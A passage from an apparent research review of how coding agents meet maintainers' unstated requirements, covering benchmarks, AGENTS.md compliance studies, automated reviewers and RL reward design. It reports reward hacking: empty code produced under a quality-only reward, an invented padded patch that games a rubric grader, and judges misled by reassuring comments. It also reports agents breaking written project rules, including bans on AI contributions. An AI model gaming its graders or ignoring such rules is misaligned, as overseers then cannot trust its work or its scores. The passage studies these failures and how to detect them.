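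Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's model as 64% cheaper than Claude Fable 5.1 and within one point of it on FrontierCode 1.1. With 100 tasks, a one-point difference is well within the margin of error. Cognition also tests other companies' models inside Devin, and Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, endorses Claude Fable 5 in *Working at the frontier* (2026), on Anthropic's website.

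The published scores don't appear to favor Cognition's products, however. Cognition published the version 2.0 results even though its own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which it beat by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. If Cognition had trained SWE-2 to suit the tasks in version 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3 would probably have shrunk on version 2.0.

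The model graders probably make mistakes, as SWE-Shield's judges did, and a single wrong verdict on a blocker reduces a good patch's score to zero. The calibration step should catch criteria that models often misread, but it can't rule out occasional mistakes on patches unlike any the maintainer tried.

### Criteria that the prompt leaves out

Cognition deliberately has some of the blockers enforce requirements that the agent never receives. It contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt for that task lists the features the agent can leave out and the minimum speed, 5,000 times that of the original. Cognition argues that models have become very good at following such detailed specifications, and that users increasingly want to give an informal request and have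 the agent infer the rest.

Version 2.0 therefore puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. The patch has to meet conditions that the prompt doesn't state but that the agent could infer from the prompt and the code. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program when a closely related part has the same bug. A thorough agent fixes both, as the golden patch for Django's two username validators did.

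OpenAI counted tests for behaviour missing from the task description as a fault in SWE-bench Verified, while FrontierCode considers some of that behaviour fair to test. The two positions partly agree, because Lu and colleagues also consider a test unfair if it requires something that is in neither the instructions nor the code base. By that rule, an agent should find the second username validator, which is in the code. The rule would not expect an agent to fix the two sympy issues that SWE-bench's task description left out, unless something in the code pointed to them.

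Applying the rule still takes judgement. A longtime maintainer may think a convention is obvious from the code when a capable newcomer would miss it. Cognition's researchers guard against this by solving tasks themselves, but only a random subset. A newcomer who was unsure could also ask the maintainer before writing any code, whereas the agent in FrontierCode has to guess.

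## Experiments in stating the requirements in advance

FrontierCode deliberately withholds some requirements to test whether an agent can infer them. Maintainers who just want good patches have no reason to withhold any. They can write instructions for agents, limit what an agent may edit, or collect rules from earlier work, and the agent can ask questions. SWE-Gate and SWE-Shield gave agents constraints that researchers had already matched to the task, and the agents still broke some of them. Maintainers have a harder job because they usually write their instructions before they know the task.

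### Instruction files and test results

More than 60,000 public repositories have a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. The file typically covers the layout of the code, the build and test commands, and the project's conventions.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on two sets of tasks. The first was 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no instruction files for agents. The second was 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects that had such files. Each agent worked both without a file and with one generated by the command that the agent's developer recommends. On the new tasks, each agent also worked with the file that the project's developers had written.

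| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | A model | −0.5% | +20% |
| New tasks | A model | −2% | +23% |
| New tasks | The project's developers | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than machine-written ones (p = 0.038), though this was one of four comparisons. Gloaguen and colleagues report a margin of 7%, but the averages in the table differ by 4.4 points.

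The agents had not ignored the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Overviews of the code did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed the tests in 53.3% of runs without the project's context file and 55.6% with it. Codex passed in 58.8% of runs without the file and 56.9% with it. The experiment was so small that, by Khatri's estimate, it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time.

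Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. One task required the code to renew a login token ahead of time, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. A sentence in the file could have specified this, but only someone who had foreseen the task would have written it.

Both studies measured success by running tests, so an instruction file that led an agent to choose better names or add a changelog entry would not have changed the agent's score. The results are fairly good evidence that instruction files don't make agents much better at fixing bugs. But neither study asked maintainers to review the patches, so the results are weak evidence about whether maintainers would accept more of them.

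The effect on output and running time is also unsettled. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a file produced about 20% less output and finished about 20% sooner. The effect may depend on what the file contains. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and in a project with faster tests, runs took slightly longer with the file.

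### How often agents follow written rules

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance directly by having agents add a function to a small web application. Each task left one choice open, such as whether the function returned a record's ID as the number 1 or as the text "1", and the tests accepted either answer.

With no relevant code to copy, all four agents preferred the same answer. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt had, however, asked them to respect the project's conventions. When code for the type of record they were working on followed one convention and code for another type followed the other, the agents copied the code for the same type about 96% of the time.

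An agent can pick up many unwritten conventions from its surroundings, which becomes a problem when developers want to replace an old convention. The researchers tried a written rule that named the new convention and gave it priority over existing code. With this rule, two agents used the new convention and passed the tests in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 with only a code example and none without guidance. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 trials.

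Agents comply much less reliably in ordinary use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a script to check each one. Among the 2,053 instructions that the researchers could check against a commit, average compliance was 59.8%. Across the relevant commits, agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions and never followed 37.3%.

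These figures are rough. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance could only be 0% or 100%. In a hand check of 94 scripts, 71.3% correctly tested the instruction. Some of the compliance may be coincidence, because there was no comparison with commits made without the file. At most 44% of the extracted instructions were explicit, practical and checkable from the commit. For example, "Run the linter" is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did it.

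The rule in Zhu and colleagues' trials applied directly to a decision the agent was about to make. The files Voria and colleagues collected contained about 24 instructions each, and the agent had to work out which ones mattered for a given change.

A model might also be less likely to follow any one rule in a long instruction file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, looked for this effect in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file required the comment `// @tracked` at the start of every new or modified function. No model added the comment without the file. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line one. Moving the rule to the bottom of the file, or contradicting it in a second file, made no detectable difference.

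Working on the task seems to have interfered with following the rule. When the agent built an analytics page, it included the comment in 98% of the component functions it wrote early in a session but only 14% of those it wrote late. McMillan had not planned to test for this decline, and another task showed no steady decline. Overall compliance also varied by task, from 45% for reorganising a sidebar to 84% for adding a button. The experiment scored a single trivial rule, so it doesn't show how agents cope when dozens of rules apply to the same patch.

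Agents may also never see a rule. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 issues from 49 projects with rules on AI contributions. In the 347 runs where the agents' software did not load the relevant rule automatically, the agents opened the file containing it in only 12.

Copying the rule into AGENTS.md raised disclosure of AI use from between 17% and 40% to between 60% and 77% for three agents, but the fourth did not improve. Where the project banned AI contributions, quoting the ban led to a refusal in only 3 of 116 runs.

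### Asking for a smaller patch

The rule against unnecessary edits is easier to state, because one sentence covers every task. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew how little a fix needed to change. For one bug that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

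The researchers measured what share of a function's tokens (its names, operators and punctuation) each patch changed, and subtracted the share that the smallest fix changed. In a 100-token function where the smallest fix changes 2 tokens and the model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The average excess across the models they tested was 0.195. It fell to 0.131 when the prompt also asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. When three programmers compared pairs of patches, the measure agreed with the majority on which was easier to review 94.8% of the time.

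Asking for minimal changes may have less effect in a whole project. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which such prompts barely helped. The paper's own study covers 7,660 test-passing patches from 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation, both of which reviewers often ask for.

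To find unneeded code, Goel and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch could be removed without a test failing, compared with 14% in a developer's. But some of those blocks may do something useful that the tests don't cover. When the researchers added a check of the program's behaviour, developers' patches had a smaller share of unneeded blocks than agents' patches. That check favours developers, though, because it also counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

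Removing unneeded code after a patch is written can also remove needed code. When the researchers asked models to justify every edit and drop any they couldn't justify, the models found about a third of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they dropped was needed. Another method removed every block that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests could pass without. It caught two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and one patch in nine stopped passing the benchmark's tests.

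### Boundary contracts

A project can also set limits for each task. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tried this in a pilot study at KPMG Korea. Their boundary contract is a short file that sorts the relevant parts of a project into four groups: those the agent may edit, must edit, may only read, and must leave alone. It doesn't describe the fix. An invented contract for the `read_size` bug might contain:

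```yaml
allowed_edit_paths: [settings.py, test_settings.py]
must_edit: [test_settings.py]
inspect_only: [upload.py]
must_not_edit: [public_api.py]
```

This would require a change to the tests and keep the agent out of other files. It would not stop the agent from renaming the `default` parameter, because that edit is in a permitted file.

In the pilot, one agent drafted the contract and another wrote the patch. The first agent worked from a prepared catalogue listing files that usually change together and recurring kinds of change, such as adding a field to a response. The second agent could still search the whole project.

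The researchers wrote 40 tasks for a company system with more than 2,900 Java and XML files, and listed in advance what each patch should change. They counted edits outside the list as extra and listed edits that the agent did not make as omitted. The same agent attempted each task once with a contract and once without.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
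| Omitted edits | 62 | 34 |
| Serious defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with all the required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable patches | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The published accuracy scores imply that the lists contained 108 expected edits. The agent made 46 of these edits without contracts and 74 with contracts, so the contracts did more than make it cautious.

The editing limits may have worked largely by showing the agent where to look. In 21 tasks, the two attempts edited at least one file in common, and acceptable patches rose from 7 to 11. In the other 19, where the attempts had no edited file in common, acceptable patches rose from 2 to 7, which was more than half of the total improvement. Eun and colleagues suggest a better comparison that would give both agents the same files but only one of them the editing limits.

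The pilot is also too limited to show that contracts work in general. It used one company's code and one agent, and it made only one attempt per condition, so it could not measure chance variation. The researchers did not run the project's full test suite. A language model drafted the assessments and only one person corrected them, so agreement between assessors could not be measured. Some patches failed because the contract was too narrow, and the pilot did not settle whether an agent should be able to override a limit it judges to be wrong.

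### When no change is needed

Sometimes the right patch is empty because someone has already fixed the bug. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applying each task's reference fix before the agent started. Agents could add tests or documentation, but any change to the working code counted as a failure. The five models made such changes in 35 to 65% of cases.

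The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which each correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

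With the last two prompts, Sonnet 4.6 discovered about equally often that the bug was gone, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs. The explicit option to do nothing accounted for most of the difference. It did not make the models worse at fixing ordinary bugs. Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72.0% of them without the option and 72.5% with it, and GPT-5.4 mini fixed 60.8% without it and 65.5% with it.

The same instruction made both models more likely to leave a partly fixed bug as it was. The researchers applied a faulty patch from a weaker model to 150 tasks, so the code still needed work. Given only the issue, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6% when the models had the option to report that the bug was gone. An agent may try the example in the issue, find that it now works, and miss related cases that are still broken.

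The instruction fails because it requires the agent to judge in each case whether the bug is gone, and the agent often gets that wrong. The instruction is still sensible, and most maintainers would probably approve of it.

### Rules with exceptions

Writing exceptions into general rules can help them fit particular cases. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules from problems in agents' earlier runs. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, what would permit an exception, what to do instead, and at which stage of the work to apply it. A rule in this form for the `read_size` patch might be "When fixing a bug in a public function, do not rename its parameters unless the issue asks for it. Keep the old names instead."

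The system merges two rules only if they cover the same decision under equivalent conditions and prescribe the same response. This avoids blending rules that merely look alike, but it could leave a project with a long list. The rules also come from mistakes in agents' runs, rather than from reviewers' comments as in SWE-Shield, and those mistakes may not reveal what maintainers care about.

### Asking before writing code

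McMillan's sessions provide some incidental evidence on whether agents ask when they are unsure of a project's requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a clarifying question instead of code in 38 of 150 sessions. It did so in 20 of the 50 sessions without an instruction file and in 18 of the 100 with one.

The file may have answered some of Opus 4.7's questions, or made the model more likely to start without asking. Almost all the questions came up in two of the five tasks. Nobody replied to them, so the sessions can't show whether answers would have improved the patches. Opus 4.7 also ran on a newer version of Claude Code than the other models, so its questions may be partly due to the software.

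In a small part of Yang and colleagues' experiment, the project's rules reserved a step for a human. At first, agents did not hand over that step in any of the 37 valid runs. They did so in three runs after a message named the broken rule.

Asking questions also helps only with decisions the agent knows are open. In METR's stdlib-js example, the agent would have had to suspect that a function like `numGraphemeClusters` existed before it could ask about it.

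### Requirements that come up only in review

Maintainers can't write down a requirement they haven't thought of. Django's maintainers had no reason to warn against `distinct()` until a user reported the errors it caused. Similarly, the question of what stdlib-js's `forEach` should return came up when METR's reviewers had two versions to compare.

Feedback on a finished patch avoids some of this difficulty, because the reviewer can respond to what the agent did. Yang and colleagues tested a simple form of it by telling agents which rule they had just broken and asking them to correct the work. GPT-5.3-Codex had run the required checks in only 1 of 25 runs unaided, and in 2 of 26 when AGENTS.md quoted the rule. It ran them in all 27 runs in which it received feedback. The other three agents did so in 31 of 35. However, these rules had been written down beforehand, and the researchers' checker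 was already set up to look for the relevant one.

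## Automated reviewers and training on reviewers' judgements

A model that reviews patches has to find the fault itself, unlike the checker in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If a model could do this reliably, projects could use it to catch faults before a maintainer reads the patch, and developers could train coding agents on its judgements.

### How a model reviews a patch

Most review tools start when somebody opens a pull request. The tool collects the diff, the code around each change and sometimes related parts of the project. A language model then writes comments on particular lines. Some tools filter out likely false alarms or rank the comments by severity before posting them.

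A reviewer can miss a real problem or report one that isn't there. Recall is the share of known problems that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its comments that are right. A tool that commented on every line would have high recall, but so few of its comments would be right that maintainers would stop reading them.

Researchers usually test an automated reviewer against the problems that human reviewers raised. Checking whether it found the same problems is difficult because two comments can make the same point in different words. In one pull request to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots, a human reviewer noticed that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the input `[1]`. OpenAI's Codex made the same point, but its comment scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU-4, a standard measure of shared phrases.

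### c-CRAB

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, March 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which uses tests instead of comparing wording. Each human comment becomes a test that fails on the submitted patch and passes once somebody has fixed the problem. The test for the keyboard comment calls the function with `[1]` and requires it to return "false" instead of crashing.

To score a review tool, the researchers have it comment on the pull request. A separate coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, revises the patch based on those comments, and the researchers then run the test on the revised patch.

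The researchers began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. A model discarded questions, praise and anything else that a test could not verify, which left 595 comments. The researchers obtained working tests for 481 of these. Finally, they gave the coding agent each human comment and kept only the comments for which its revision passed, so human reviewers score 100% by construction. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

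| Tool | Comments per pull request | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent (open source) | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |

At least one of the four tools succeeded on 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%), so a project running all four would have missed more than half of what its human reviewers noticed.

Some of the misses are debatable. Only 42 of the tests run the code. The other 192 inspect its text and can require one particular fix. In a pull request to PostHog, an analytics product, a reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no length limit, in place of a field limited to 200 characters. Claude Code also noticed the limit but suggested raising it, so it failed the test, which checks for `TextField`. Zhang and colleagues defend the verdict because a higher limit only postpones the problem, but Claude Code's comment would still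 have alerted a maintainer to it.

The scores could also be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the coding agent revised the patches without a review, so it may have fixed some of the problems on its own.

c-CRAB measures recall and doesn't penalise false alarms. As a partial check, two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. If that rate held generally, a tool that leaves seven comments on a pull request would leave about one useless comment each time. A useful comment can also be one that the maintainers would never have bothered to make, and the contributor still has to deal with it.

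### Design decisions in the Linux kernel

Many of the objections in c-CRAB concern a definite fault, but *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) studies cases in which the submitted code works and the reviewers preferred another design. One kernel patch had to clear a large block of memory so that a program could not read old data left there. The kernel already had a fast function that clears the block in a single operation, and another that clears it in pieces and keeps the system responsive by letting the processor switch to other work between them. Both clear the memory correctly, and the better choice depends on how the kernel is set up.

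The DesignReviewBench benchmark is drawn from 6,542 discussions between January 2025 and August 2026 on the mailing list for the kernel's memory-management code. The researchers kept cases in which reviewers had weighed at least two options and the merged code differed from the original proposal. After checks by two models and two people, 79 design trade-offs from 72 sets of patches remained.

Three language models score each tool's findings against the known trade-offs, giving 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. On 100 sampled pairs, the models' average scores correlated at 0.945 with those of two human evaluators. Recall (R) averages the best score for each known trade-off, and precision (P) averages the best score for each finding. F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) combines the two and is high only if both are high.

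The same researchers built a reviewer called DesignLore, which draws on the project's own history:

1. A model reads old review discussions and records each design decision, including the problem, the options, the arguments for and against them, and the outcome.
2. The system sorts these decisions by the kind of code that raised the question, so a new patch can lead to a relevant decision about a different file.
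3. The reviewer looks up decisions relevant to the new patch, lists possible concerns, and checks each one against the current code before reporting it.

DesignLore could consult only discussions from 2021 to 2024, which predate all the benchmark's patches. All the tools in the table ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
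| OpenCode, a general coding agent | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 | $0.033 |
| OpenCode with a search of old emails by meaning | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.211 | $0.058 |
| Codex | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.211 | $0.021 |
| Sashiko, the Linux Foundation's kernel reviewer | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 | $0.101 |
| DesignLore, built on OpenCode | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 | $0.050 |

DesignLore also needed about $325 of model use to process the old discussions. It did best on every measure of accuracy but still missed more than half of the 79 trade-offs. Its lead over Sashiko in recall amounts to about four trade-offs.

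Some of the findings that lower a tool's precision may be valid. A finding counts as wrong unless it matches a trade-off that the human reviewers discussed, and there is only about one such trade-off per set of patches. A tool that raised five valid concerns about a patch might therefore have a precision of only 0.2.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the historical knowledge. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Sashiko's F1 rose to 0.255, almost the same as DesignLore's with GPT-5.6 Luna, and DesignLore's rose to 0.297.

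The history alone also helped little. When Zhou and colleagues gave OpenCode the recorded decisions, its precision rose from 0.136 to 0.159, but its recall fell slightly, from 0.236 to 0.217. Sorting the decisions did not improve recall either. Recall rose to 0.411 only when the agent also had to list its concerns and check them. No version listed and checked concerns without the history, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase depended on the history.

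Another kind of context is the record of how the coding agent worked, including its failed attempts and the tests it ran. Fan (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave model reviewers such records for 339 agent-written patches. Four ways of presenting the record each raised average recall by 4 to 7 percentage points over reading the diff alone. However, recall was measured against a list of problems that a model-based procedure had produced by comparing the patches with reference solutions, so the list may include differences that no maintainer would mind.

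### Verdicts that change when the code doesn't

The instructions given to an automated reviewer can change its verdict even when the code stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked models to pick the better of two pieces of code, one of which was known to be good. They varied only the instructions, for example by adding a distraction or a hint that favoured one position. Accuracy rose when the hint favoured the right answer and dropped when it favoured the wrong one. For one GPT-based judge comparing tests written by models, a distraction cut accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%; guessing would give 50%.

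Cosmetic changes to the code can have a similar effect. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that model judges were more likely to accept wrong code when it contained comments saying it was correct, or when its variable names were longer.

An occasional wrong verdict from an automated reviewer is a nuisance in ordinary review, where a maintainer still reads the patch. It is more serious in training, because an agent makes thousands of attempts and training reinforces whatever the reviewer rewards.

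### Why test results don't reward unwritten requirements

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. For coding agents, the usual reward is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others on the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is called the advantage, and attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at fixing the Django username pattern:

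| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one symbol in each validator | 1 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 |
| Adds forty lines of duplicated code | 1 | +1 |
| Fails the tests | 0 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 |
| Fails the tests | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the one-symbol fix and the forty-line fix equally. If all four attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task, however much the patches differed in quality.

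A project can turn some requirements into tests, as SWE-Gate did, and those requirements would then affect the reward. Researchers need another source of reward for the rest.

### Similarity to the merged patch

An early alternative was to reward an agent for writing patches similar to those the maintainers had merged. For *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected about 11 million merged pull requests and selected bug fixes with a linked issue for training. An answer in the wrong format got a reward of −1. Any other answer got a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matched the merged patch. The score was twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts.

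This reward can reflect requirements that nobody wrote down, because the merged patch presumably met them. But it measures them only through spelling. In the invented `read_size` example, the maintainers wanted this line:

```python
text = clean_value(text)
```

An agent that writes `text = text.strip()` fixes the reported crash. Its line shares 12 characters with the maintainers' line, and the two lines have 43 characters in total, so it scores 2 × 12 ÷ 43 = 0.56. The lower score is partly justified, since the agent ignored the project's helper. But `text = clean_value(name)` scores 0.88, even though it crashes every time because there is no variable called `name`.

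The trained model, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, then the best result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. To get this result, the researchers had it write 500 patches per issue and used tests to help choose one. The result shows that imitating merged patches can teach a model to fix bugs, but not that maintainers would find the patches easier to accept.

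### Scores from linters and other analysers

Tools such as linters can provide a reward for the requirements they check. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward that uses Pylint's 0-to-10 score for a program.

A model trained only on such a reward can score well by writing code that does nothing, because that code contains few faults. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), which describes the training method REAL, reports that a model rewarded for quality alone exploited the reward. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), the model produced empty code or only comments. REAL therefore combines the quality reward with one for passing tests.

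Kadam trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with a combined reward, as part of a larger comparison of ways to improve code quality. An analyser found 13.6 and 14.9 fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines in the trained models' code than in single attempts by the original models.

Other measures barely changed, despite this apparently large gain. The trained model got four tries, so the fair baseline was to let the untrained model write four versions too and use analysers to help pick the best. A separate model judge's ratings of the trained models' code differed from this baseline by at most 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Two human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher than the baseline, well within the margin of error of 0.26.

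The effect on correctness is unclear. On HumanEval+, an older set of short programming problems, training lowered the larger Gemma model's pass rate by at least 7.7 points. The smaller model's pass rate rose by 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. Kadam found no significant change for either model on contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

Sending an analyser's findings back to the model, without any training, had a similar result. For all four models tested, it removed over 60% of the maintainability problems, but the judge preferred the best-of-four baseline. These results are good evidence that models can learn to satisfy an analyser, but they only weakly suggest that people will find the code easier to maintain.

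### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can cover more than an analyser because a language model decides whether the patch meets each criterion. The reward is usually the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. FrontierCode scores a patch in much the same way once it has passed the blockers.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric to choose training examples for a ByteDance model. At each step of a task, the agent proposed several actions, and a grader model picked the best one based on how well it followed a sensible workflow, gathered useful information, planned, and avoided errors. The researchers then trained the agent only on runs whose final patch passed the tests. For the baseline, they chose examples using the tests alone.

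| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks with avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.0% | Not reported |
| Chosen by tests | 36.6% | 32.7% |
| Rubric, three proposals per step | 39.3% | 31.3% |
| Rubric, five proposals per step | 42.6% | 27.8% |

The avoidable errors included trying to open a file that doesn't exist. With 500 tasks, the gain from three proposals could be chance, but the gain from five is more convincing. The grader could also see the golden patch, and the baseline had no equivalent, so some of the improvement may have come from steering the agent toward the right file. The criteria cover how the agent works, but not whether the patch follows the project's conventions.

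Other researchers use rubrics written for individual issues. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes criteria that include which functions to edit and what must stay unchanged, so they could be used to reward an agent for staying within scope. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores the repository before writing the rubric. The resulting criteria identified some faults that the available tests missed, but a minority were redundant or, like the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, too specific.

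Researchers can train the reviewer in a similar way. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a model for covering a checklist of points drawn from the code changes, and adjusts the reward by comparing the review's length with that of a reference review. Its developers chose checklists because they expected a model to find ways to please a judge that gave only a general opinion.

### Learning from merge decisions

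Maintainers have already accepted or rejected millions of patches, and a researcher could train a reward model on those decisions. The model would learn to score accepted patches higher than rejected ones, and its scores would serve as the reward for a coding agent.

Decisions to accept or reject patches are poor labels for training a reward model. Peralta and colleagues found that most rejections do not reflect a clear failure by the agent, so the model might learn to recognise duplicates, neglected projects or unpopular contributors. Acceptances are also unreliable, since many involve no independent reviewer and others follow repairs to the patch.

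It might be better to compare the first version of a pull request with the version the maintainers merged. Both versions address the same problem, and many of the differences are improvements a reviewer asked for. Fan used such pairs to develop the procedure for generating review comments. But some later changes have nothing to do with review, and the comparison leaves out everything that reviewers tolerated.

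There is little research on reward models of this kind. Kadam's review covers 124 studies that trained models to write better code. The minority that aimed at readability or maintainability used cleaned-up training examples, analysers or general-purpose model judges rather than maintainers' decisions.

### A padded patch that satisfies its grader

The following invented example shows how a rubric that seems reasonable can reward the wrong patch. The task is again to stop `read_size` from crashing on "10MB ". One attempt is the maintainers' own solution, which adds a call to `clean_value` and one test. The other attempt is this:

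```python
def read_size(text, default=0):
    """Convert a size such as "10MB" to bytes."""
    # Robustly normalise the input so every edge case is handled.
    text = text.strip()
    if text == "":
        return default
    try:
        return int(text[:-2]) * UNITS[text[-2:]]
    except Exception:
        # Degrade gracefully on malformed input.
        return default

def test_read_size_trailing_space():
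    assert read_size("10MB ") is not None

def test_read_size_malformed():
    assert read_size("10MX") is not None
```

A model grades both attempts:

| Criterion | Weight | Maintainers' patch | Padded patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the project's tests | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the change in comments | 20 | No | Yes |
| Handles invalid input | 20 | No | Yes |
| Tests more than one case | 20 | No | Yes |
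| **Reward** | | **0.4** | **1.0** |

The comments sound confident but add no information. The error handling hides mistakes that the maintainers want users to see. Both new tests fail on the old code, as a regression test should, but they would still pass if `read_size` returned 0 for every input. If these were the only two attempts, GRPO would give the padded patch an advantage of +1 and the maintainers' patch −1, so training would make the better patch less likely.

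Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and scientific questions instead of code. They trained a small language model on rubric scores and had three stronger models check the results. When a weak grader scored the medical answers, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. The weak grader often gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion, or for a point the answer never made.

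A better grader reduced the rejections to between 15% and 21%, but the answers still got worse. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but much longer and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics explains this. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding a fault. The evidence is correlational, since they did not train a model on a more balanced rubric. Still, the same imbalance would be a problem for code review, where maintainers often object to things that a patch should have left out.

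Researchers can watch for gaming during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a second, stronger judge from a different model family also grades the answers every 20 training steps. A training judge that is always a little too generous would raise every score by about the same amount, so if its scores keep rising while the second judge's fall, the model has probably learned to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled method, in which researchers plant a known bias in the grader and observe how the model comes to exploit it.

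The evidence for code is less direct. Reassuring comments mislead model judges, and REAL's quality-only reward produced empty programs. But Kadam found no study that measured whether a bias toward length makes trained models write worse code.

### Which requirements models can check or learn

The clearest success is with formatting and the other rules that analysers enforce, because tools can check them consistently and training reduces violations. Even without special training, stronger models broke fewer of these rules in Kadam's comparison of 13 models, where the number of maintainability problems had a correlation of −0.96 with programming contest scores. But Sun and colleagues found no consistent improvement between older and newer models on SWE-bench tasks. The results may differ because Kadam's models mostly wrote short, self-contained functions, which don't have to fit into a surrounding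 project.

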